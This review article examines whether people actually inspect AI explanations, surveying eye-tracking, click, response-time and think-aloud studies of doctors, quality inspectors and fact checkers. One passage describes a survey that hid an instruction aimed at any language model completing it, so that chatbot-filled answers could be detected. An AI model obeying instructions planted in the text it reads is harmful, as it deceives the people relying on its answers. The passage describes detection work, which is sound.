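# Do people inspect AI rationales? Evidence from eye tracking, clicks and think-aloud studies

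## What counts as inspecting an AI rationale, and how it is measured

AI systems that give advice often show grounds for it, such as coloured patches on an X-ray, a ranked list of the inputs that counted most, a written justification or a list of steps. Researchers call these grounds an explanation or a rationale, interchangeably. Large language models have added another kind, the reasoning trace, which is the text a model produces before its final answer. Users see it in full or as a summary. Whether a trace accurately describes what produced the answer is a separate problem, which researchers call faithfulness. Many plans for human oversight of AI assume that someone reads the rationale before accepting or rejecting the advice. Researchers can test that assumption with process tracing, which means recording people's gaze, clicks, timing or speech as they reach a decision.

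In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) simulated an intensive care unit, with a mannequin as a patient with sepsis. A nurse asked the doctor how much intravenous fluid and how much noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, the patient should get over the next hour. After the doctor named two doses, a large screen near the bed showed the doses that an AI system recommended, with four panels of explanation. One panel described in words how much better the system rated its recommendation than the alternatives. Another gave the predicted change in the patient's risk of dying soon, a third ranked the five inputs that weighed most, and the last showed the three training examples with the most influence on the system. The doctor looked at the screen and either kept the first doses or changed them.

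### The steps inside "a human reviewed it"

A note in the patient's file might read "AI recommendation reviewed by physician". The phrase covers six events, each of which can happen without the next: the system displayed the rationale, and the doctor looked at it, read it, understood it, checked it against the evidence, and let the result influence the dose.

A glance at the corner of a screen is enough to notice that an explanation exists. Reading it takes longer, and the doctor may still not understand it. For example, a doctor can read that the system rates one dose slightly above another without knowing what the rating measures. Evidence checking means going back from the AI's output to the original material, such as a monitor, an X-ray, a source document or a piece of code. If the third panel ranks blood pressure first, the doctor can look at the vital signs monitor to see whether the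 pressure really is low. Full inspection means looking at the rationale, reading it and testing it against something else, all before the decision.

The usual argument for showing explanations depends on most of these steps working in sequence. In Nagendran and colleagues' account, the user sees an unsafe recommendation with an explanation, notices a defect in the explanation or finds nothing in it that would justify such an odd recommendation, and therefore rejects the advice. But a doctor who already knows that a dose is dangerous can reject it without looking at the explanation, so a correct rejection doesn't prove that the doctor inspected it.

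Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without looking for information that contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which divides the resulting errors into two types. Omission errors occur when a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it, and commission errors occur when a person follows a system's directive that is wrong. Rationales matter mainly for commission errors, because a warning that never appears has no explanation. The definition covers what people look for as well as what they decide, and their final answer alone does not show what they looked for.

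### Asking people

The cheapest instrument is a questionnaire. Did you read the explanation? Was it useful? Do you trust the system?

Questionnaire answers are weak evidence about inspection. Weng, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Modeling Learner–Technology Interaction Through Multilevel Gaze Transition Dynamics to Inform Usability*, note that questionnaires measure how people perceive their use of a system, which may differ from how they use it. They cite an e-learning resource that had earned good satisfaction ratings but that many participants could not use. Trust ratings have a similar problem. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior, since a person can distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

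*How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference* (Cho and Lim, 2026) tracked the eyes of 23 students as they read chatbot answers that displayed their sources in four different layouts. All 23 said that the way an answer showed its sources influenced their trust, but their trust ratings did not differ detectably between layouts. The correlation between time spent looking at the sources and rated trust was 0.10. With so few people and a single question about trust, the study could have missed a modest link. Still, Nagendran and colleagues also found no correlation between how useful doctors rated each explanation and how often they looked at it.

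### Eye tracking

An eye tracker films the pupils to work out where on a screen, or in a room, a person is looking. The eye moves in jumps, and each brief pause between them is called a fixation. Before or after the session, the researcher outlines the parts of the scene that matter, called regions or areas of interest. In the intensive care case, these were the mannequin, the monitor, the paper chart and the AI screen, with a smaller region for each of the four panels.

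Time to first fixation measures how soon someone noticed a region, and dwell time is the total time they fixated on it. *Strategic Gaze* (2026) defines a transition as a move of the gaze from one region to another. Transitions are important for studying inspection because looking from the explanation to the patient's chart and back is about the closest thing to evidence checking that an eye tracker can detect.

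Weng and colleagues trace the practice to a 1950 study of military pilots' eye movements during instrument landings. The researchers took frequent fixations on a dial as a sign that it was important, and long ones as a sign that it was hard to read. Most later work rests on the eye–mind assumption, formalised by Just and Carpenter, that the eye stays on an item for as long as the mind is processing it.

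That assumption is useful but often false. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect in earlier experiments, where participants had opened enough information to tell that the automation was wrong but followed it anyway. Gaze data can show that a person looked at a text, and a run of fixations along successive lines makes it likely that they read it, but neither shows that they understood it.

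Cho and Lim warn that a long dwell may come from careful reading, but also from confusion, dense text or a failed search. Total dwell time can also hide differences in behaviour. Two of their layouts, a row of source cards and a side panel, drew similar totals of about 9 and 11 seconds out of a minute. Participants looked at the cards ten times on average, for just under a second each time, and at the panel about four times, for around three seconds each time. The tracker's average error was 1.2 degrees, which is over a centimetre at the participants' viewing distance. That is comparable to the size of the smallest source labels, so a look at one of these labels is easy to confuse with a look at the sentence beside it.

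Shares of gaze can also be interpreted in more than one way. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants assessed shift plans with AI advice. When the advice came with explanations, the median share of fixation time on the advice area rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and participants looked less intensely at the shift plan itself. The paper suggests that explanations reduced the need for manual checking, but the figures would look the same if people had just checked less, whether or not they still needed to. The advice area also had more to read, which must account for some of the rise.

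### Clicks and response times

If a designer puts the rationale behind a button, the software can log who opens it. Click logs cost almost nothing and work in ordinary products with thousands of users, where eye tracking is impractical. They also show that someone chose to see more. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, used clicks, pages visited and time spent as indicators of how intensively people verified the system's output.

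What happens after the click stays unknown, and the absence of a click proves little where the material is partly visible anyway. The button also gets in the way of what it measures, since some people who would have read an open panel will not bother to open a closed one. Different traces of the same behaviour can even point in opposite directions. At one level of detail in *Check the box!*, participants whom the researchers had told about system errors spent 121 seconds on average, against 234 in the control group, yet they clicked slightly more, 33 times against 28. By the clock they were the less careful group, and by the click count, if anything, the more careful one. (Individuals varied widely on both.)

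Response time, the interval between the appearance of the advice and the decision, is most informative when it is short, because nobody can read a 200-word justification in two seconds. A long interval is ambiguous, since the person may have been reading closely, struggling or distracted. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people predicted whether university students would drop out, saw an AI suggestion and then decided again. The second decision took four times as long with a prose explanation as with none, and the paper attributes much of the difference between formats to the length and complexity of the material. Final decisions that took over 20 seconds were right 66.8% of the time, compared with 75.1% for those that took under two seconds. Hard cases probably took longer, which makes response time a poor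 measure of how carefully people considered the advice.

### Hidden instructions and thinking aloud

A more direct test of reading is to hide an instruction in the rationale and check who follows it. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) did this in a survey where people rated how assertive a text was. One explanation contained the line "To show that you've read this much, please ignore the question and select '6'". Another sentence told any language model reading the text to choose 1 instead, to catch respondents who had a chatbot answer the survey. The survey also asked multiple-choice questions about the explanation's content, without letting people go back to it. Those questions test whether people took in anything they read, which the hidden instruction does not.

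Obeying a hidden instruction is good evidence that someone read that sentence, but failing to obey is harder to interpret. Spillner and colleagues put their instruction in the explanation for the easiest case, where the AI agreed with the answer every participant had already given, and they concluded that they had hidden it too well. The instruction also told participants to pick the wrong answer, so some may have read it and sensibly refused. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* removed failures from its data. That is reasonable for a study of how readers judge a text, but the remaining data can't be used to estimate how often people don't read the text.

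The remaining method is the think-aloud study, in which people say what they are thinking while they do the task, and the researcher records and codes the transcript. It reveals more than any other method about whether people understand a rationale and why it did or did not change their decision. If a doctor says that the third panel makes no sense because the patient's pressure is fine, that sentence shows that the doctor read the panel, checked it and found a problem. Nagendran and colleagues list three drawbacks. Talking can change how people approach the task, it adds to their mental load, and the transcripts usually need qualitative rather than quantitative analysis. The first drawback matters most for measuring inspection, because people who have to fill the silence may well read out a panel that they would have ignored alone. Think-aloud studies are therefore better at showing how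 people use a rationale than how often they do.

### Accepting advice and telling good from bad

The last step, the decision, is the easiest to record, and most experiments depend on it. Overreliance means accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Neither rate means much alone, since someone who accepts everything never underrelies and someone who rejects everything never overrelies. Oversight requires people to discriminate between right and wrong advice, which is measured as the share of right advice they accept minus the share of wrong advice they accept.

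To illustrate why this matters with invented numbers, suppose the advice is right in 75% of cases, each decision has two options, and adding a rationale has the following effect.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 67.5% |
| Advice with rationale | 85% | 55% | 30 points | 75% |

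People accept more of the advice, both right and wrong. The gap between the two acceptance rates stays at 30 points, so they have become no better at telling right advice from wrong, but their final decisions improve by 7.5 points. The improvement comes entirely from more often following a system that is usually right. If the advice were right only half the time, the same change in behaviour would leave accuracy at 65%, and with worse advice accuracy would fall. A rise in accuracy therefore does not show that anyone used the rationale to catch errors.

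Real data can look much like this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only an overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with a written explanation. The first group accepted 67.8% of right advice and 56.2% of wrong advice; the second accepted 77.4% and 64.6%. Discrimination, the gap between those two rates, barely changed, from 11.6 to 12.8 points, while accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%.

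Some researchers prefer a measure from signal detection theory. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats acceptance of correct advice as the hit rate and acceptance of incorrect advice as the false alarm rate. Discrimination is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The general readiness to accept advice is c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], with lower values meaning greater readiness. On this scale, the invented example does show a small gain in discrimination, with d′ rising from 0.78 to 0.91. But c falls from −0.14 to −0.58, a shift more than three times as large. The simple gap and d′ can disagree when rates are near 0 or 100%, so it helps to check which one a study uses.

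Accepting an AI's wrong answer is not necessarily overreliance. If advice is right nine times in ten and a person cannot tell when it is wrong, accepting all of it may be the best available policy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability of siding with the AI when its answer differs from the person's own, and overreliance as siding with it more often than an ideal decision-maker would, given the same information. It then splits the shortfall in performance into two losses. Suppose the better of human and AI alone scores 75 and the ideal decision-maker scores 85, which leaves 10 points to gain. An ideal decision-maker who had to side with the AI exactly as often as the participants do would score 83, and the participants score 73. The loss from following the AI too often or too seldom is (85 − 83)/10,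 or 0.2, and the loss from poor discrimination is (83 − 73)/10, or 1.0. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from misjudging when to follow the AI, since the participants follow it about as often as they should.

This approach requires recording the person's own answer before they see the advice. Otherwise, a final answer that matches the AI's may only mean that the person and the AI reached it independently. The acceptance rates reported by Mishra and colleagues include such matches because their participants saw the advice from the start. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered before seeing the advice. A drawback of this design appeared in the dropout experiment, where people were less likely to give up their first answer the longer they had spent on it.

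For decisions on a continuous scale, such as a dose, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor first chooses 100 ml of fluid an hour, the AI recommends 300, and the doctor settles on 150. The weight is (150 − 100)/(300 − 100) = 0.25, meaning the doctor moved a quarter of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it gives erratic results when the two are close. For example, if the first estimate is 100, the advice is 110 and the final dose is 120, the weight is 2. Whether 0.25 was too much or too little depends on whether 300 was a safe dose. A doctor who studied all four panels before settling on 150 would also get the same 0.25 as one who never looked at them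 and moved a little towards the advice as a precaution.

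## Eye tracking of doctors who receive AI advice

Gaze records can often show whether a doctor looked at the AI's explanations, which a change in the prescribed dose cannot. Nagendran and colleagues had 19 intensive care doctors wear eye-tracking glasses while each treated six simulated patients. The doctors had between two months and 14 years of experience in the specialty.

The AI system was fictitious, and the researchers wrote its recommendations. These were safe for four of the six patients and unsafe for two, meaning a drastic under- or overdose of fluid, noradrenaline or both. The advice for the first patient was always safe, so that doctors would not distrust the system from the start. The advice appeared on a 60-inch television with an explanation in each corner. The explanations changed corners between patients, so that a habit of looking at the top left first would not favour one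 of them.

### Dangerous doses and the four explanations

The doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen per patient when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, a difference of 37% (p = 0.002). Nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, and that difference was not statistically significant.

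An earlier workshop abstract on the experiment, *Eye-tracking of clinician behaviour with explainable AI decision support*, reported that attention to the explanations did not differ between safe and unsafe advice. That claim was too strong, because the average of 94 fixations is a quarter higher than the average of 75, and both averages have wide margins of error. A rough calculation from those margins puts the true difference between about zero and 40 extra fixations, and 40 would be an increase of more than half. In the full paper, the researchers report that they had too few doctors to detect a significant difference. They also used a statistical test meant for separate groups, although every doctor saw both safe and unsafe advice. Comparing each doctor's fixations under the two kinds of advice would probably have been more sensitive, because some people look around more than others.

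The test measures whether doctors look at the panels more when the advice is unsafe. A doctor who carefully read all four panels for every patient would show no difference, so even a much larger study with the same result would not show that doctors ignore explanations.

The doctors did look at the explanations. The researchers calculated how much gaze each region would receive if the eyes wandered at random, given how much of the doctor's view the region filled. All four explanations received more than that. The ranking of inputs drew 3.3 times as much gaze as chance would predict, the comparison with alternative doses 4.2 times, the predicted risk of death 5.3 times and the training examples 6.1 times. The vital signs monitor drew 12.5 times as much. But chance is a low baseline, because a random gaze would mostly land on walls and equipment, so a doctor who glanced at a panel and gave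 up on it could still exceed it.

The researchers acknowledge another limitation of the design. For any given patient, the four explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or dangerous, so even a doctor who read them closely would find no sign that a dose was dangerous. The experiment therefore could not test whether a visibly poor explanation leads doctors to reject poor advice.

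The doctors' later ratings did not match well with where they had looked. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the explanations 3.2 for usefulness overall but gave the training examples only 1.4. Yet the training examples drew the most gaze relative to the space they took up. The most likely reason is that their panel was full of text, while the ranking of inputs was a chart that a doctor could take in quickly. The doctors may have needed many fixations to find out that the examples did not help them. A designer would still remove different panels depending on whether they used the questionnaire or the eye-tracking data, and neither measures whether a panel improved a decision.

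The number of fixations showed no clear relation to how far doctors moved towards the AI's dose. Doctors blinked 23.7 times a minute while looking at the AI material and 12.0 times while looking at the patient, monitor and chart. People tend to blink less when they concentrate, so this is a weak sign that the doctors paid closer attention to the clinical evidence.

### Who stopped the unsafe doses

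The eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for only 19 of the 38 doctors. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38, but its gaze results come from the same 19 doctors as the earlier findings, so they are not an independent replication. These 19 were also more junior than the whole group, as 32% had at least five years of experience in intensive care, compared with 55% of all 38.

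The researchers told the doctors that the system had performed well on past patient records but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients. Each time the doctors named their doses, before and after the advice, they also rated their confidence and said whether they would like help from a senior colleague, or a second opinion if they were already senior. At the end, the researchers asked whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses automatically.

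Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, a difference of 54 percentage points. That is a good result, but the researchers had deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme, and more doctors would presumably have accepted a moderately bad dose.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 92%, for unsafe advice rejected. This includes doctors who would have let the dose through but had asked for a senior opinion. No senior colleague took part, so the 92% rests on the assumption that one would have caught the error. Doctors asked for help in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, in 57% after unsafe advice and in 36% after safe advice. Junior doctors asked far more often than senior ones, 70% against 28%. When these requests are counted as rejections, the two groups have similar rejection rates for unsafe advice, at 94% and 91%.

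In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the bedside nurse, played by a member of the research team, had three scripted attempts to persuade the doctor not to stop the machine. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave way and let the unsafe dose go ahead.

After the AI's advice appeared, the doctors looked at the chart and the monitor no more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Festor and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors did not try to find out what was wrong with the unsafe recommendations. Another possible explanation is that the doctors had already checked the evidence and judged the advice against their own answer. Each doctor had just examined the patient and named a dose of fluid and a dose of noradrenaline. A doctor who had settled on a little noradrenaline would not need to go back to the chart after seeing a recommendation for far more. The doctors'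 final noradrenaline doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute and from the safe ones by only 0.04. For fluid, the two differences were about the same.

### A card that points back to the X-ray

*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) studied a different situation, in which the AI's verdict is on the screen while the doctor is still deciding and its errors are plausible. The 56 participants all had clinical training: 26 were medical students on hospital placements, 18 were resident doctors and 12 were attending physicians. Each judged 24 chest X-rays for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. The AI's advice was right on 18 of them and wrong on six, and nobody told the participants how reliable it was.

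Half of the participants had a button labelled "View evidence". It opened a card that named a region of the X-ray to check and the signs to look for there, such as blunting of the sharp angle between the diaphragm and the ribs. The card was meant to send participants back to the image, and it gave no diagnosis of its own, no confidence score and no coloured overlay. The other half saw the same screen without the button. The researchers also varied a background text about how serious a mistake would be, but this had no detectable effect on gaze.

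On the wrong advice, the two groups compared as follows. The last row follows from the other percentages.

| Wrong advice only | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze switches between AI advice and X-ray, per case | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Gaze switches per second | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Dwell time on the X-ray | 4.26 s | 5.12 s |
| Advice rejected | 51.2% | 56.5% |
| Advice adopted with no recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
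| Advice rejected after a recorded check | 17.3% | 25.0% |
| Any recorded check | 28.6% | 37.5% |

The gaze results are the firmest. Participants with the card went back and forth between the advice and the X-ray about two and a half times more per case, and they spent 0.86 seconds longer on the image. Both effects were larger when the advice was wrong. Participants also took longer over the case as a whole, so the share of decision time they spent on the image did not change. Switches per second rose somewhat too, so the longer decisions don't account for all the additional switching.

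Participants' decisions changed less. Participants with the card rejected 5.3 percentage points more of the wrong advice, which Han and colleagues do not treat as evidence of better diagnosis. They still adopted wrong advice in 43.5% of cases, on a question with two possible answers.

The figures for checking need more careful interpretation because only one group had a card to open. The software recorded a check if a participant zoomed in, examined part of the image closely or opened the card. A participant who opened the card but never zoomed in would therefore be recorded as checking, while the same person in the other group would not, even if they looked at the X-ray for just as long. This biases the measure towards more recorded checks in the group with the card. The stored data did not distinguish between these actions, so the researchers could not recalculate the figures using only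 the actions available to both groups.

Despite this advantage, the fall in unchecked adoption of wrong advice, from 37.5% to 31.0%, was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). The paper does report a significant difference between the card's effects on unchecked adoption of right and wrong advice (p = 0.03). For right advice, the estimate points towards more unchecked adoption with the card. Doctors might be dividing their effort sensibly, or a button offering evidence might reassure people who never press it.

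Han and colleagues do not report how often participants opened the explanation card. Because opening it counted as a check, participants can have opened it in at most 37.5% of the cases with wrong advice.

That makes the gaze results harder to interpret, because the averages include the cases in which the card stayed closed. The button may have reminded people to check. Or the groups may have differed from the start, since 15 of the 28 participants with the card were students, compared with 11 of the 28 without it, and the statistical models did not adjust for training. Less experienced readers may need to look back and forth more. The recorded checks also exclude ordinary looking, which needs no click. In both groups, participants rejected the advice without a recorded check in roughly a third of the cases where it was wrong.

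### What prompts a closer look

In both the intensive care and X-ray experiments, doctors looked more when the advice was wrong. The intensive care doctors looked more at the recommended doses, while the X-ray readers looked back and forth more between the advice and the image. This difference may be partly due to what the explanations contained. Three of the four panels in intensive care described the system itself. Only the fourth, a ranking of inputs, could direct a doctor to a particular reading on the monitor, and doctors looked at it least relative to its size. The X-ray card contained little except directions to the evidence.

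The explanations can't be credited with all of this, because the experiments differed in too many other ways. The X-ray readers had the evidence beside the advice and had not committed to an answer beforehand. Even without a card, they switched between advice and image six times per case. Only the comparison within Han and colleagues' experiment isolates the card's effect, and it suggests that people check modestly more when pointed to the evidence than they otherwise would.

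There is also a question of what the doctors were responding to. They cannot react to an error as such, only to something that looks wrong to them. In the X-ray experiment, moreover, the wrong advice always accompanied the same six images. Those images may simply have been harder to read, and the researchers' adjustment for difficulty was coarse. (This does not affect the comparison between the groups with and without the card, which saw the same images.)

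*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) measured disagreement directly. It tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists who each judged 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. In the first round, they saw the AI's diagnoses without an explanation. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images and diagnoses with explanations that named the visual features behind each diagnosis and outlined them on the image.

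When the dermatologists saw only the AI's diagnosis, they made 14.2 fixations per image if they ended up agreeing with it and 19.6 if they disagreed. When they also saw explanations, the figures were 16.7 and 22.7. In both rounds, they made over a third more fixations when they disagreed. The explanations added a few fixations per image whether or not the dermatologists agreed, probably because there was more to look at. An average fixation lasted 0.31 seconds, so the extra fixations that came with disagreement took less than two seconds per image.

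Dermatologists who doubt the AI may look longer, those who look longer may find a reason to disagree, or difficult images may cause both. The reported counts also do not separate looks at the explanation from looks at the lesion, so they cannot show whether anyone checked the explanation against the lesion. Average accuracy, weighting melanomas and moles equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations. The explanations always came in the second round, so practice or greater diligence may have contributed to the gain.

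### Boxes that draw the eye

Many clinical systems offer no explanation beyond a box around something suspicious. The box both gives the advice and marks the evidence for it, so a doctor who looks at the box is also looking at the evidence. But people's eyes jump to anything that appears suddenly, so a look at the box doesn't necessarily mean the doctor decided to inspect it.

*Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the gaze of nine senior specialists during 42 live colonoscopies. The AI system drew 817 boxes where there was no lesion, nearly three a minute, and 65% of them attracted the doctor's gaze. A typical box was visible for about a quarter of a second, but when one attracted the doctor's gaze, it usually held it for 1.1 seconds. The doctors may have used that time to recognise a fold in the bowel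 wall and dismiss it, or their eyes may have taken that long to drift away. Gaze data can't distinguish the two.

The 65% probably overstates the boxes' effect. Luo and colleagues counted an attraction when the gaze moved closer to the box for at least a tenth of a second, soon after it appeared. Gaze sometimes moves that way by chance, and the live examinations included no period without AI for comparison. A separate experiment with recorded videos compared five doctors' gaze with and without the box visible. The box drew their gaze about 26 pixels closer to the marked spot on average, a small shift on a screen 1,920 pixels wide.

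On still images, boxes can lead to something more like checking. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays twice, first with boxes and later without. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, spent 1.3 seconds longer on it and took 4.9 seconds longer over the whole image. Their gaze also covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs, so the box did not stop them from searching elsewhere. Some of the difference may come from the fixed order, since familiarity with the task may have made the radiologists quicker in the second session.

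The three radiologists behind these averages differed widely. On the 12 healthy X-rays where the researchers had placed a false box, two radiologists accepted it in 8% of cases and the third in 67%. The third was also the fastest. On images with correct boxes, that radiologist took a median of 5.2 seconds and looked at 53% of the lungs, while the others took 13 to 15 seconds and looked at 74% to 86%. The third radiologist was also quick without boxes, so the AI did not create the habit. With three people, these results only suggest that false boxes are most likely to mislead those who search least.

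Experience does not explain the pattern, since the fast reader had five years of it and the other two had 11 years and one year. Experience did matter in a different respect in *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, where Belde, Kapaj and colleagues compared six trainees with six expert radiologists on 50 X-rays. They divided each image into a grid and measured how much the order in which a person looked at the squares varied. The trainees' viewing became less systematic when the screen showed AI markings and confidence scores, and it stayed that way after the researchers removed the AI. The experts' viewing did not change detectably, but a comparison with only six experts could easily miss a moderate change.

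AI support appears to narrow radiologists' search in breast screening. According to Matsumoto and colleagues' summary, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues) found that radiologists with AI support spent more time on the lesions, covered less of the breast and were more accurate. A narrower search works well as long as the AI marks the right places.

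### When the AI marks nothing

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader detected 71% of these cancers without AI and 39% with it.

The readers also made slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases (0.44 instead of 0.47), a statistically significant difference. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the full study, gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases where the AI marked nothing. Over that time, the drop amounts to less than one fixation, which seems unlikely to explain so many missed cancers. The readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed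 it because the AI had not marked it, or they may have looked elsewhere in the breast, but the average rate doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

These are omission errors, and doctors' tendency to look harder at wrong advice does not extend to them. The intensive care doctors could see that a recommended dose was far from their own, and the dermatologists had a diagnosis to dispute, but someone reading a mammogram that the AI left unmarked has no advice to disagree with. These errors are probably less common in practice than in the experiment, since missed cancers made up nearly a quarter of the set and are far rarer in routine screening.

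False alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the 14 cancer-free cases that the AI had wrongly marked, up from 21% without AI. One normal mammogram in AuntMinnie's report suggests a reason. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI, even though the system had placed three marks on the images. The scores beside those marks put the suspicion of cancer at 35%, 35% and 10%, and the readers may have found these low numbers reassuring.

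## Eye tracking of inspectors, fact checkers and programmers

In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) studied how people search for faulty chocolate bars when an AI system points to the evidence. Any deviation from the standard bar is a fault, so the judgement is simpler than with an X-ray, where a doctor still has to decide whether a marked shadow is a tumour. Each of the two experiments had 30 participants from a university pool. They saw photographs of a mould of 81 bars and had five seconds per photograph to decide whether one of the bars was faulty.

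### Boxes on chocolate bars

Before each photograph, participants saw the AI's verdict on the mould, "faulty" or "okay", for 1.5 seconds. In half of the AI trials, they saw only this verdict. In the other half, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". The AI was fictitious, so the researchers could choose its errors. It missed a real fault on 10% of the moulds and raised a false alarm on another 10%. On a further 10%, the verdict "faulty" was right, but the box marked an intact bar instead of the real fault. The researchers did not tell participants how often the AI erred.

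The second experiment is the better test, because all its faults were fine fractures, the hardest type to see, and the lighting was uniform. It had these results:

| Type of mould | Wrong decisions, verdict only | Wrong decisions, verdict and box | Looked at the fault, verdict only | Looked at the fault, verdict and box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% | 73.5% | 93.9% |
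| Faulty, box on an intact bar | 29.3% | 54.1% | 74.9% | 53.6% |
| Faulty, AI verdict "okay" | 43.1% | 50.9% | 68.9% | 68.4% |
| Intact, AI verdict "faulty" | 9.5% | 6.7% | – | – |
| Intact, AI verdict "okay" | 2.8% | 2.2% | – | – |

Errors almost disappeared when the box was in the right place, but nearly doubled when it marked an intact bar. With a misplaced box, participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds without boxes, and they looked at the fault on only about half of these moulds. Most of the errors therefore probably occurred because participants never looked at the fault. The gaze data on mammogram readers could not show whether their errors had the same cause. The first experiment, which used easier faults, showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with misplaced boxes raising errors from 17.2% to 27.4%.

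These participants did inspect the AI's rationale. They looked at the box, saw an intact bar and often concluded that the AI was wrong about the mould. Explanations are supposed to help people catch errors in roughly this way, but when the box was misplaced, this check led participants to reject a correct verdict. A misplaced box looked exactly like a false alarm, and half of the moulds with a box around an intact bar had a fault elsewhere, so participants could only tell whether a mould was faulty by searching the other bars. On false alarms, however, participants decided a full second faster with the box and made no more errors.

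Müller and colleagues compare this with a classifier that labels a picture as a dog but highlights the grass. Most people would assume that the highlighting was wrong, not that the picture shows no dog. The difference may be effort, since anyone can see the dog at once, but checking 80 other bars takes time.

Overall, the boxes helped. When error rates are weighted by the number of moulds of each type, participants with only the verdict accepted 76.4% of right verdicts and 26.3% of wrong ones. With boxes, they accepted 91.5% and 28.8%. Discrimination therefore rose from about 50 points to 63, whereas the added explanations in the used-car experiment had hardly changed it, probably because a participant can check a box at a glance. Nearly all of the gain was on moulds where the AI was right and participants without a box had failed to find the fault in time.

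Müller and colleagues concluded that there was little overreliance. If participants had trusted the boxes blindly, they would have called moulds with false alarms faulty, and they would have done very well with misplaced boxes, because the AI's verdict was still right. If they had taken the absence of a box as proof that a mould was fine, they would have overlooked more of the faults that the AI missed. This last argument is weaker than the others, because errors on missed faults did rise by 7.8 percentage points. The rise was not statistically significant, but 30 participants are too few to rule out a real effect.

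The researchers also point out that nobody can call behaviour overreliance without first deciding how much checking is worth the effort. A long search for one bad chocolate bar among hundreds may not be worth it. That seems right, and the participants clearly didn't follow the verdicts blindly. But they did rely on the box to decide where to look, and measures of overreliance that count only accepted verdicts would miss this. Two thirds of the moulds were faulty, far more than in most factories, and people may search less when they rarely find faults.

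### Claims with the evidence beside them

In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 54 people a task closer to ordinary chatbot use. Each participant judged 12 claims as true or false, with a passage of supporting evidence on the screen. Four claims came without AI advice, four with right advice and four with wrong advice. The advice was a brief suggestion, and the researchers did not vary whether it came with an explanation, so the experiment is mainly informative about how people check evidence.

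| | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental load, rated from 1 to 7 | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |
| Confidence, rated from 1 to 7 | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Right decisions | 78% | 77% | 82% |

Participants looked at the claim and evidence most when they had no advice, and more when the advice was wrong than when it was right. The second difference matches the clinical experiments and is a little easier to interpret than the X-ray result, because the researchers wrote both right and wrong advice for every claim.

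Mental load was lowest with right advice, which fits the gaze data. Compared with no advice, confidence rose by 0.71 points with right advice and by 0.57 with wrong advice, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Participants became more confident with wrong advice even though it led them to spend extra time on the evidence.

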